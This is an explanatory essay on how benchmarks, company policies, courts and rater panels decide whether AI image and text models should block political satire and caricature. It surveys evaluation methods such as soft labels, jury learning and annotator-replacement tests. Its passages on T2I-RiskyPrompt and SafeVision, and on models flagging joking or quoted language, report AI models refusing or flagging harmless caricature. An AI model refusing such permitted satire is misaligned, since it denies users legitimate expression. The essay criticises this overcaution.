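A model's score depends on who decided which answers were right. Readers of a published result can easily miss this, because the test builders' definition of "unsafe" often appears only in an appendix. In several tests, that definition includes political satire.

### Tests that treat caricature as unsafe

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents 6,432 prompts for testing how readily image generators produce risky pictures. Two of its 14 risk categories are political. One covers "any image depicting political leaders or public officials", and the notes on Donald Trump include his official portraits. The other, "political metaphor", covers criticism expressed through symbols. For 32% of the prompts in that category, the recorded reason for the risk was "satirical or exaggerated representations of political leaders, including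 caricatures".

The team based its categories on the usage policies of seven companies and generators. It reasoned that politically sensitive content provokes public controversy, but most important political speech does too.

The main measure is the share of prompts for which a generator produces the risky content at least once in two attempts, so a lower number counts as safer. Stable Diffusion 3 produced it for 94% of the political metaphors. A generator that refused every request for a caricature would get a perfect score. The team's list of "unsafe keywords" for this category includes "caricature", "satire" and "critique", and matching prompts against the list caught 90% of them. A filter could therefore score well here by blocking words like "satire".

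Such a test is useful to a company that has banned these pictures and wants to know whether its ban works. For anyone else, the political scores measure how well a model follows a rule they may not agree with, and an average over all 14 categories combines those scores with scores on gore and pornography.

In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to sort images into "safe" and nine harmful categories. The "political" category covers "all the images that contain political content", including protests, political memes and political cartoons. An ordinary election poster would count as harmful under this definition. Cartoon A, which shows a head of government as an animal, could also count as "hate", a category that includes mocking an individual.

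To justify the political category, Xu and colleagues cite an OpenAI rule against images of politicians, Midjourney's ban on images for political campaigns, and reports that Baidu's generator blocked prompts about Chinese leaders and Tiananmen. These restrictions have little in common. Midjourney wants to keep its product out of elections, while Chinese companies have to suppress criticism of their government. A test that combines them penalizes a model both for producing campaign images and for allowing criticism of a government.

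Only 62 of the 2,454 images in the main test are political, so a model that labeled all of them safe would lose at most 2.5 percentage points on the overall score, which is easy to overlook. Xu and colleagues designed their model so that users can change its policy without retraining. A platform that welcomes cartoons could delete the political category, but the published accuracy of 92% would not show how well the model follows the edited policy.

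### What Harm-P counts as harm to a politician

Many researchers test their models on Harm-P, the collection of memes about US politics from *MOMENTA*. Its definition of harm includes defamation, emotional disturbance and damage to someone's public image. The definition doesn't require a false statement, so "defamation" is much broader here than in court. *MOMENTA* describes one example meme as somewhat harmful to Joe Biden during an election but arguably neither hateful nor offensive. Of the 1,706 harmful memes with a labelled target, 963 target an individual, usually a celebrity or a well-known politician.

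Pan, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read as You See*, wrote guidelines to help small models match labels like these. The guidelines for Harm-P list satirical attacks intended to "insult, humiliate, discredit, or ridicule public figures" as harmful. These guidelines raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 60% to 65%. In a printed example, a model's output without guidelines played down an offensive meme as common political satire. With guidelines, the model labelled it offensive, which the team presents as an improvement.

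In their error analysis, Pan and colleagues say that models sometimes treat memes labelled harmful as mild ridicule that is normal in politics, and that in such cases the labels may be wrong. Models trained on Harm-P's own labels reach over 90% accuracy, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini without such training. Some of that gap probably comes from learning what Harm-P's annotators meant by harm, which would not help a platform that uses a different definition.

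### What developers let people make

Until March 2025, OpenAI's image tools refused to depict people such as Donald Trump and Elon Musk. The company then began allowing depictions of public figures unless they opt out. Joanne Jang of OpenAI described this as a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm, according to Global Village Space, a news site. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) said politicians had either decided against opting out or didn't know they could.

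The change also makes the *SafeVision* categories outdated. Xu and colleagues justify treating images of politicians as harmful by citing OpenAI's rule against them, but a model that follows that rule would now refuse images that OpenAI allows.

Other OpenAI rules still limit satire. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) ban impersonation and political campaigning. *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A single cartoon like A seems to be allowed under that definition, but a satirist who generates hundreds of images against one candidate before an election might break the rule.

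OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, which survives in a copy on an unofficial website, is stricter about photographs. It bars users from editing a picture of a real person without that person's explicit consent, and from creating one to harass, intimidate "or otherwise harm" them. If the copy is accurate, the effect on satire depends on what OpenAI means by harm, since satirists often want to damage a politician's reputation.

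OpenAI tightened its rules for Sora, its video generator, in October 2025 after the actor Bryan Cranston and other performers objected to fakes of themselves. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that the company still saw "strong free speech interests" in letting people depict historical figures, if their estates agree. Bernice King, Martin Luther King's daughter, had asked people to stop making such videos of her father. In March 2026 OpenAI described further controls on likenesses and said every Sora video carries visible and invisible signs of its origin (Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*). A visible mark would help viewers of B, the realistic video of a minister, unless someone cropped it out.

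OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports how the newest image models handle prompts designed to produce unsafe pictures. The two versions showed the user an unsafe image for 1.09% and 1.41% of the prompts, compared with 1.64% for the previous model. These figures count images wrongly allowed under OpenAI's own definition of unsafe, and don't show how often the models refuse a harmless caricature.

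Midjourney's 2024 rules, as Xu and colleagues summarise them, focus on purpose and prohibit images for political campaigns or for influencing an election. A could break that rule if someone made it to turn voters against the head of government, even if the picture is mild. They also cite Google's bans on harassment, hate speech and pornography, but no Google rule against political images as such. Under Google's rules, A would be a problem only if it amounted to harassment.

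xAI has been the most permissive of the four, and it had to retreat on sexual images. In January 2026, after people had used Grok to undress women in photographs, X said that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. That restriction would presumably also stop someone from putting a president in a bikini as a joke. Half a year later it sued Minnesota over the state's ban on nudification tools, so the company accepts some limits of this kind but doesn't want a state to write them.

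The disputes over Sora and Grok were about likeness and nudity, and so were the changes that followed. Those changes make D, the sexualised protest image, harder to produce, but have little effect on A.

### Courts

Courts have the best claim to legitimacy as a source of reference labels. Unlike panels of paid raters, judges hear both sides, publish their reasons and can be overruled by a higher court. Evaluators can also use the published reasons to check whether a model reached the right verdict for a sensible reason.

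Courts decide what the law may punish, not what a platform should host. For example, a children's art site has good reasons to remove pictures that no American court would punish.

Legal labels can still limit which answers count as correct. If a country's law clearly requires a platform to remove an image, leaving it up is an error there, whatever the company's policy permits. But the evaluator has to name the country, because D would probably get different labels under American and German law.

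A company could show D to Americans and block it for Germans, provided its model can give a different answer for each country. Using one answer worldwide is simpler, but it applies one country's law to everyone. If the company always follows the strictest country, Germany's protection against sexual humiliation applies in Texas, and another government's ban on mocking its leaders could apply there too.

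### A written policy, and the company that writes it

A written policy is the most practical standard. Users can read it before they post, reviewers can quote the sentence they applied, and evaluators can check a model's answer against the text. It can also settle questions that courts leave open, such as whether to label B.

A model can follow a bad policy perfectly. Meta may have applied the wording of its bullying rule correctly when it left up the fake video of the health campaigner. If the written rule is the only standard, a model that makes the same decision is scored as correct, and the campaigner has no grounds for complaint.

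This matters more when one company writes the policy, builds the model that applies it and publishes the score. When OpenAI began to allow pictures of public figures, the same picture of Trump stopped being a violation. A company can improve its score by editing its rules, and an outsider who sees only the score can't tell whether the model got better. Companies have ordinary reasons to prefer rules their models can follow, so this can happen without bad motives.

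Defenders of company policies can reply that somebody has to write the rules. When a few companies control most of the audience and most of the image generators, it is a weak defense to add that customers can leave if they dislike those rules. Outside review, like the Oversight Board's review of Meta, is a better answer. Developers of image generators could at least publish a dated version of the policy with every score and let outsiders test the model on satire requests that the policy allows.

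### The public and the likely audience

Which insults people should have to tolerate depends partly on community norms, and a few lawyers and engineers in California are too narrow a group to represent them. An evaluator could instead survey a representative sample of the public. This would also show when a company's rule differs greatly from what most people think.

Majorities are a poor guide to satire, though, because satire often attacks what the majority values. A popular president's supporters could outvote the cartoonist, and most people might consider mockery of an unpopular minority harmless. The US Supreme Court rejected "outrageousness" as a test in *Falwell* for a similar reason. One way to avoid this problem is to ask the public narrower questions, such as whether they took B for a real recording, instead of whether it should stay online.

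A depiction's likely audience knows its references better than the general public does. Someone new to the two-buttons meme, for example, could easily misread it. Readers of a satirical site also know what to expect from it. Evaluators will therefore get better evidence of what a depiction means if they recruit raters from its likely audience.

But the audience for cruelty often enjoys it. If the followers of an account that harasses the volunteer in C were the judges, they might call every clip of her hilarious and harmless. The audience is therefore a good judge of what a post means, but a bad judge of whether it should be allowed. Posts also spread beyond their first audience, as Kohls's video of Kamala Harris did. The relevant audience then includes the people who see the post now, who may know nothing about the original account.

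### The person depicted

The person depicted is the only one on this list who is judging their own humiliation. The volunteer in C knows whether she has lost friends over the clip or become afraid to go to work, while a stranger may find it mild only because they have nothing to lose. Consent rules for sexual images rest on the idea that the depicted person's judgment should count, which is a strong idea for private people.

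Using the depicted person's view as the general standard would let politicians veto criticism of themselves. Erdoğan wanted the whole of Böhmermann's poem banned, so a test that took his view as correct would label even the six lines that the Hamburg court allowed as degrading. A model trained on such labels would learn to flag satire of the people who complain most.

OpenAI's opt-out gives public figures a limited veto of this kind. If a head of government opts out, a cartoonist can't use the tool to make A, whatever the cartoon criticises. This restricts the cartoonist less than a court order would, because they can still draw it by hand, but the politicians most eager to opt out may be the ones who most need to be satirised.

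A defender of the subject's authority could limit it to sexual images and to private people. In other cases, the subject's complaint would be evidence of harm, and someone else would weigh it against the value of the criticism. For D, this seems right to me only with reservations. Many politicians would refuse consent to an image that makes a serious point, but the alternative is to let strangers decide how much sexual humiliation a woman in politics should accept.

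### Opinions and rules

Raters can supply any of these standards, but the meaning of their labels depends on the evaluator's instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) distinguishes descriptive labelling, in which raters give their own view, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply a rule whether or not they agree.

For D, a descriptive question would be "Do you find this picture degrading?" A prescriptive one, based on Meta's rule, would be "Does this picture put a real person's face on a nude or nearly nude body?" Someone could answer no to the first and yes to the second without contradicting themselves.

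If raters disagree about whether D degrades the politician, the evaluator has learned that opinions differ, and more training for the raters would only hide this. Disagreement about whether the body is nearly nude means that the rule is unclear or somebody has misapplied it, so training and better wording should help.

Röttger and colleagues had separate groups label the same tweets for hate speech. Agreement was poor within the group that gave its own opinions and within the group that received only a short definition, but much better within the group that received detailed guidelines. The practice sessions for *MOMENTA* similarly improved agreement.

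Many evaluators don't choose clearly between descriptive and prescriptive questions. They give raters a vague definition, let them fill the gaps with their own opinions, and then treat the majority answer as correct. If a model disagrees with the label, nobody can tell whether it broke a rule or matched a minority opinion. Evaluators who want the views of the public or the audience should ask descriptive questions, and those who want to enforce a policy should ask prescriptive ones. Scoring a model against several opinions raises further problems, which soft labels partly address.

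### Whether models follow the policy they are given

A written standard is useful for moderation only if models apply it. In June 2026, Zhang, He and colleagues tested this in *SafePyramid* with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. Each conversation came with three versions of a policy, and the model had to list every rule the conversation broke.

In the simplest version, the model could check each rule separately. The next version added exceptions that excuse a violation and conditions that make a rule stricter. In the hardest version, the team rewrote the policy with invented concepts so that a model couldn't rely on its usual safety standards. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 systems tested, listing exactly the right rules for 54.0% of conversations in the simplest version, 35.3% with exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% with invented concepts.

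These scores look worse than they are because a single misjudged rule makes the whole answer count as wrong, and the 3,000 policies contain 61,699 rules, or about 21 each. If a model judged each of 21 rules correctly 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the complete list right in about 53% of conversations (0.97²¹). A moderator who only needs to know whether a post should come down could tolerate some of those errors.

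The drop from 54.0% to 35.3% is more relevant to satire, because policies usually treat satire as an exception, as Meta's does. The test added conditions and exceptions at the same time, so it can't show how much of the drop came from each. It also contains no satire or pictures, and newer models may do better.

A model could also reach the right verdict without using the policy at all, if the policy happens to match its own habits. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, looked for this in September. They gave four models the same texts under three different rules:

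- The wording rule makes a text unsafe if it contains clearly offensive language.
- The intent rule makes it unsafe if the author supports or encourages harm.
- The instructions rule makes it unsafe if it explains how to cause harm.

Asking how to kill a person and get away with it breaks the intent rule but not the instructions rule, because the question contains no instructions. Llama-3.1-70B classified the question as unsafe under both rules.

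Texts where two rules require different answers are the most informative. A model that ignored the rules and gave the same answer twice would never get both right, and coin flips would get both right a quarter of the time. When the intent and instructions rules required different answers, the models got both right on 6% to 53% of the texts, depending on the model and the dataset.

For satire, the wording and intent rules are the more useful pair. A cartoon that mocks a politician's racism by putting a racist line in their speech bubble breaks the wording rule but not the intent rule. When these two rules required different answers, GPT-5.2 got both right for 41% to 78% of the texts. The study also found that models often flagged joking or quoted language as unsafe under the wording rule, even though the rule makes allowances for it.

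The exact percentages are doubtful because some of them contradict each other. On one dataset, GPT-5.2 is listed as right on 86% of the texts under the wording rule and 86% under the intent rule, so it must have been right under both on at least 72%. But the published figures are 69% for texts where the two rules agree and 41% where they differ, and no weighted average of those two can reach 72%.

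The labels are also uncertain. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, such as offensive wording and the author's neutrality, and a formula turned the scores into a label for each rule. Five people then checked 200 texts. Their majority agreed with the formula on 98% of the texts for the instructions rule but only 84% for the intent rule. On intent, two checkers agreed just 71% of the time on average. A model marked wrong on intent may have interpreted the author's intent differently, as people do.

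Still, the method would suit satire. An evaluator could ask a model to judge D under American defamation law and then under Meta's rule on sexualised images. If the model removes D both times, it is probably applying its own standard. Zhang, Peng and Loftin point out that whether a model applies a rule is a separate question from whether anyone should use that rule. A correct switch on D would show that the model can follow either standard, but people would still have to choose between them.

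### The four depictions under three standards

The choice of standard changes a model's score even when its answers stay the same. Suppose a model leaves up A and B and removes C and D, and D is plainly artificial. Removing D is an error under American law but correct under German law and Meta's rules. Removing C is probably correct under German law, but Meta might have left the clip up under its own reading of its rules.

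The European column mainly reflects German law, because the European Court of Human Rights leaves national courts some room to decide such cases.

| | American law | European law | Meta's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, politician as animal | Protected | Lawful, unless it is sexual or aims at religion or ethnicity | Stays up, unless the animal is an attack on ethnicity, religion or a similar trait |
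| B, realistic video of a minister | Uncertain, leaning towards protected | Risky if viewers can't see that it is fake; professional makers must disclose that it is | Stays up, possibly with a label |
| C, the same kind of video of a volunteer | The volunteer has a real chance of winning | Probably unlawful | May stay up as Meta reads its rules; the Oversight Board would remove it if it ridicules her |
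| D, sexualised protest image | Protected if plainly artificial; possibly a crime if it looks real | Probably unlawful in Germany, even if plainly artificial; hard to predict in Strasbourg | Comes down if it shows her nude, nearly nude or in a sexual pose |

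## How to score a model when qualified judges disagree

Choosing a standard doesn't end the disagreement about hard cases. Seven judges in Strasbourg applied the same Convention to Otto Mühl's painting and split four to three. A sceptic can build an argument on splits like this one:

1. Anyone who evaluates a judgement needs a correct answer to compare it with.
2. A question has a correct answer only if competent judges agree on it.
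3. Competent judges disagree about borderline depictions.
4. So nobody can evaluate a model's judgements on borderline depictions.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the sceptic is wrong only if at least one of them is false.

### Testing the premises

Competent judges disagree about borderline depictions, but a split panel doesn't prove that a depiction is borderline. Some judges may be applying different standards without realising it, and others may be inconsistent. All the texts in *Consistency is Key* had divided earlier raters, but on 38% of the texts in its offence task, new raters were fairly consistent, both with each other and with their own answers two weeks earlier.

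The claim that a correct answer requires agreement is weaker. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes how often a model gives the true answer, which may be unknown, from how often it matches human labels. Doctors can disagree about whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, but the patient either has it or doesn't. Some questions about satire also have a true answer whether or not judges agree on it. B, the realistic video of a minister, is either synthetic or not, and some definite share of its viewers took it for a real recording. A court can also reach an answer without unanimity, as when the gallery that showed Mühl's painting won its case despite three dissents.

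The question "Is D degrading?" may have no hidden answer of this kind. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two reasons why a question can lack a single correct answer. It can be ambiguous, because there is too little context to tell what the speaker meant, or vague, because a concept in it is poorly defined. The account's history might show what the maker of D meant by this sexualised protest image, but only a definition can settle what counts as degrading. Even without a definition, some answers are wrong by anyone's standard, such as describing D as a flattering campaign portrait.

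Evaluators can sometimes score a model without a correct answer. If a model forecasts that 60% of raters will call a picture degrading, an evaluator can check the forecast by asking raters. If the model gives opposite verdicts on the same picture an hour apart, one of them must be wrong, even if the evaluator can't tell which.

The sceptic is partly right. If two verdicts are still defensible after the evaluator has named the standard and supplied the context, no score can show which one the model should have given. But the evaluator can still measure other things.

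### The highest score a model can get

Disagreement between raters limits how often any model can match them. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, treat each expert's answer as the toss of a biased coin that lands on the majority answer with probability *p*. If a test has several groups of items, with *n* items and majority share *p* in each group, the expected accuracy is

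$$E(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{\sum_k n_k\,p_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Suppose ten people rate 100 pictures. They split 10 to 0 on half of the pictures and 6 to 4 on the other half. A model that always gives the majority answer will match a randomly chosen rater on

$$\frac{50 \times 1.0 + 50 \times 0.6}{100} = 80\%$$

of the pictures. No model can do better without knowing which rater it will face, so a score of 78% would be almost perfect.

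The limit disappears if the evaluator uses the majority's answer as the reference label. The same model then scores 100%, while the average rater scores 80%. So James is right to pass on the advice not to treat agreement between people as a hard ceiling for machines. But a company could also advertise that its model "beats human raters by 20 points" when the model has only predicted the raters' majority answer.

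Elangovan and colleagues checked their formula on 500 chest X-rays. They used the majority vote of five radiologists as the label for each X-ray and scored three other radiologists against it. When the five were unanimous, the other three were about 95% accurate. When the five split 3 to 2, accuracy fell to 63%, close to the 60% the formula predicts.

Disagreement also hid the models' weaknesses. In spotting medical devices in the images, the radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98 on unanimous cases, more than 22 points ahead of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. On the 3-to-2 cases, the radiologists fell to 0.72, slightly below the models' average of 0.76. A benchmark with only borderline cartoons could therefore make a poor model look as good as an expert. Elangovan and colleagues recommend separate scores for each level of agreement, which would require a satire benchmark to include plenty of easy pictures.

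Small panels make this sorting unreliable. If the public is evenly divided on a picture, five randomly chosen people will still all agree one time in 16.

The 80% average can also hide very different groups of raters. In the example, the same four people might be in the minority on every disputed picture. Those four would match the majority label on only half of the 100 pictures, and the other six would match it on all of them. The average would still be 80%, but it would come from two groups with settled views rather than ten people who each waver.

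### Scoring a forecast of the split

An evaluator can record the proportion of raters who gave each answer, called a soft label, instead of only the majority's answer. If six of ten raters call D degrading, its soft label is 0.6, and the model's task is to predict that number. The evaluator can ask the model for a probability, or ask it the question many times and count how often it answers "degrading".

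The usual score is cross-entropy, where lower is better. If *q* is the share of raters who said "degrading" and *p* is the model's forecast, then

$$\text{cost} = -\left[\,q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

When ten raters split 6 to 4 on a picture, a forecast of 0.6 for the majority answer gives an average log loss of 0.673, and a forecast of 0.99 gives 1.848. Almost all of the second figure comes from the four raters whose answer the model assigned a 1% probability.

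Suppose the majority answer is "degrading" for all 100 pictures in the example. The table compares three models that would each score 100% against the majority labels.

| Model's forecast | Cost on a 10-to-0 picture | Cost on a 6-to-4 picture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.848 | 0.929 |
| Always 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.778 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 on unanimous pictures, 0.6 on split ones | 0.010 | 0.673 | 0.342 |

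The always-0.8 model has the right average, but it makes the same forecast for easy and hard pictures, so its loss is higher than a perfect forecast's on both. Even a perfect forecast has a loss of 0.673 on a split picture, because the raters themselves disagree. Evaluators can subtract this unavoidable part to get the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect forecast.

A soft label reflects the opinions of the people who supplied it. If all ten raters had belonged to the politician's party, the label for D might have been 0.9, and a model would have needed to forecast 0.9 to score well. Ten raters is also a small sample. A 6-to-4 split is consistent with anywhere from about 31% to 83% of the wider population finding the picture degrading, so the third decimal place of a model's score on one picture means very little.

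### Choosing the jury

A soft label of 0.6 doesn't show who disagreed. It could mean that all ten raters found D hard to judge, or that all the women on the panel found it degrading and none of the men did. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to soft labels and proposes modeling each rater separately.

Their system is trained on a dataset in which every rater has labelled some items and given some personal details. It learns to predict how each rater would rate a new item. The user then chooses the composition of an imaginary jury, for instance six women and six men. The software draws many juries of that composition from the raters, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

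Gordon and colleagues tried this on toxic comments with 18 moderators of online communities. The share of non-white members was 2.9 times as high in the juries the moderators chose as in the dataset's pool of raters, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. Replacing the pool with these juries changed the verdict on 14% of the comments. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everyone.

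For D, a platform could compare a jury of women who have held public office with a jury of cartoonists, if enough people from each group had labelled the training data. If replacing a single juror reverses a jury's verdict, the platform knows that the verdict is fragile.

The word "jury" is too strong, however, because the system only predicts how the jurors would vote. They never see the picture or talk to each other. A company could also try different juries until it got the verdict it wanted. The 14% figure is evidence that the choice of jurors matters, but not that the moderators' juries made better decisions. Jury learning shows whose judgment was used, but someone still has to justify that choice.

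### Whether a model can stand in for a rater

Evaluators often want a model to do the labelling because people are slow and expensive. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether this is justified. The test measures whether the model agrees with a group of human raters at least as well as one of their own members does, not whether it is correct. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

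1. The evaluator sets one rater aside.
2. For each item, the evaluator works out what share of the remaining raters agree with the model, and what share agree with the absent rater.
3. The evaluator calculates how often the model does at least as well as the absent rater, and how often the absent rater does at least as well as the model.
4. A statistical test checks whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the rater's figure minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the cost of human work, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
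5. The evaluator repeats this for every rater and corrects for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The study tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks ranging from judging restaurant reviews to describing skin lesions. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal model under this test always gives the majority answer. With the 6-to-4 picture, if the absent rater belongs to the minority, the majority answer matches six of the other nine people and the rater's answer matches three. If the absent rater belongs to the majority, the model and the rater both match five of the nine. The model therefore always does at least as well as the absent rater without ever giving the minority's answer. That is a serious drawback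 for D if the four dissenters are the only raters who have been targets of such images. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified test for cases where minority opinions matter.

The original test also needs the same people to rate all the items, which crowd workers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks how much alpha falls. Alpha can fall by up to 10% of the human disagreement, so if the people's alpha is 0.5, the mixed panel's can be 0.05 lower. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%).

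One of the 20 datasets, EPIC, is about irony, and its human raters had an alpha of only 0.20. Swapping in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's labels raised alpha to 0.24, while swapping in labels from Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, lowered it to −0.06. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when human alpha is below 0.1. The English sarcasm study's alpha of 0.23 is just above the 0.2 threshold.

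In simulations with two groups of raters who held different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. To correct this, Omar and colleagues suggest either running the test separately within each group or failing any model that makes the panel agree noticeably more than people do. Separate tests are more useful for satire because they show whose views the model fails to match.

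### When more than one answer is defensible

Evaluators usually make raters choose a single answer, which can create a majority where none exists. Suppose ten raters consider C, the fake video of a charity volunteer. Three think it must come down, two think it must stay up, and five think either decision would be reasonable. With a forced choice, these same opinions could produce a 7 to 3 vote for keeping the video if those five all choose "keep", or an 8 to 2 vote for removing it if they all choose "remove".

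When forced to choose, models and people can favor opposite answers. A model that chooses "remove" when in doubt will seem to disagree with raters who choose "keep" when in doubt, even if both consider the same answers reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) therefore let raters select every answer they find reasonable. Eight of the ten raters would select "remove" for C and seven would select "keep". If the evaluator accepts any answer that at least half the raters select, both answers count as correct.

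Guerdan and colleagues compared this with the standard method on 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The standard method sometimes picked a model that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method picked. Simulations in an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), suggest that one rating per item with an extra option such as "maybe" is as useful for choosing a model as three ratings without it.

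That version also shows that soft labels don't determine which model is best. In a case study on toxic comments, KL divergence favoured Claude 3.5 Sonnet when measured in one direction and Mistral Small when measured in the other. One direction mainly penalises a model for missing answers that people give, and the other for giving answers that people don't. An evaluator should decide which error matters more before looking at the results.

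Accepting several answers makes a test easier to pass. If one rater's support is enough to make an answer acceptable, as in the study of invented harm, hardly any answer can fail. Requiring support from half the raters is stricter, and for A, the cartoon of a head of government as an animal, it would probably make "keep" the only acceptable answer.

### Tests that need no agreed answer

An evaluator can also change one detail of a depiction and see whether the verdict changes. Nobody has to agree on whether B should stay up to see that the minister's party shouldn't matter. The expected effect of other changes depends on the standard:

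| Change | American defamation law | German law | Meta's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the politician's party | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Turn the minister into a private person | Can make the maker liable for a clip like B; no effect if the image is plainly artificial | Can make a clip like B unlawful; little effect on D | Can bring a clip like B down as bullying; no effect on D |
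| Add a clear parody label | Protects a clip that viewers might otherwise believe | Can correct a false impression, but doesn't excuse an insult | May affect whether B needs a warning label; no effect on D |
| Repeat or reword the question | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Replacing the minister with a private person should never make removal less likely under any of these standards. A model that removes B but leaves up an otherwise identical C has ranked the two clips in the wrong order, even if experts can't agree on either clip.

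Swapping parties takes care because the joke may depend on what the politician did. The Hamburg court allowed the line about rubber masks because it recalled police violence under Erdoğan, and might not have allowed the same line about a president with no such record. Evaluators can invent two politicians with identical records, but that won't show how the model treats real ones, so it would be sensible to use both real and invented pairs.

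The evaluator should report the direction of the differences as well as their number. Suppose a model gives different verdicts on 20 of 100 pairs. If it is harsher on the left in ten and on the right in ten, it is erratic but not biased overall. If it is harsher on one side in 18 and on the other in two, its removal rate is 16 percentage points higher for mockery of one side than for mockery of the other.

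A model set to always give its most likely answer will give the same verdict each time it is asked the same question. The evaluator should therefore also vary the wording and the order of the options, to check that the verdict is based on the picture. In the Collective Intelligence Project's post *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, some models changed their classification of an ambiguous item nearly every time the prompt template or the order of the categories changed.

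#### A published example

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a paired test of political even-handedness in November 2025 and released it for others to use. Each pair contains the same request from opposing political viewpoints. According to AINews, the test had 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including humour. A grader model checked whether the two responses were equally helpful, how often the tested model refused, and how often it volunteered opposing arguments.

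Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. In May 2026, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* applied the same definitions and grading prompts to newer models. The scores were 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 82% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 53% for Grok 4.3. Differences in the requests or the grader may explain part of Grok's drop. In the same paper, training a model to treat both sides consistently raised its score from 82% to 98% and cut its refusals from 4% to none.

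The grader is a weak point. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and had GPT-5 grade a sample as a check. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A test of moderation verdicts would avoid this problem because a program can check whether two verdicts match, but a test of caricature requests would still need someone to judge whether the model put as much effort into mocking one president as the other.

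The language of the prompt and who appears to be asking can also affect the results. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's grading rubric across languages and found that political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models and found that those that leaned further left by default also moved further right when the prompt described the asker as a conservative Republican. A paired test for satire should therefore keep the asker constant, then be repeated in full with a different asker.

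A model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. If it removes every picture of a politician, it will pass the party swap and the repetition test. The evaluator can catch this model by adding changes that *should* alter the verdict, but this won't catch a model that makes all the right distinctions and is too strict throughout. To detect that, the evaluator needs some clear cases with known answers, such as A under American law.

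### When to send the case to a person

If a model can predict which posts people will argue about, a platform can send those posts to human reviewers. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tested this on 1,000 items from a hate-speech collection that keeps each rater's label. They had GPT-5.4 Nano judge each item five times, each time with instructions to focus on one of harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. The model chose "keep" or "remove" each time and wrote a justification. A program then checked whether at least four of the five verdicts agreed and how similar the justifications were.

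| Verdicts | Justifications | Items | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Disagree | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Disagree | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most on items where the five versions wrote similar justifications but reached different verdicts. One such item complained that "these people" were destroying everything "we" had built. The versions cited much the same features, but those focused on harm and community norms would have removed the item, while those focused on free expression and the law would have kept it. The split may reflect a real conflict of values, or it may arise because it's unclear who "these people" are. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between these explanations.

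The prediction is useful but far from precise. Its correlation with human disagreement was 0.41. It had an F1 score of 0.59 at finding the quarter of items that people disagreed about most, compared with 0.51 for the best simple alternatives and 0.40 for flagging every item. The five verdicts fell short of four-fifths agreement on 762 of the 1,000 items, so a platform that escalated all of those would save little work. Agreement between the five versions also doesn't always mean that people agree. Wawer and Chudziak consider items with matching verdicts and similar justifications suitable for automatic decisions, yet people disagreed more about these items than about those with matching verdicts but different justifications. There were only 41 of these items, though, and none of the 1,000 was chosen to test satire.

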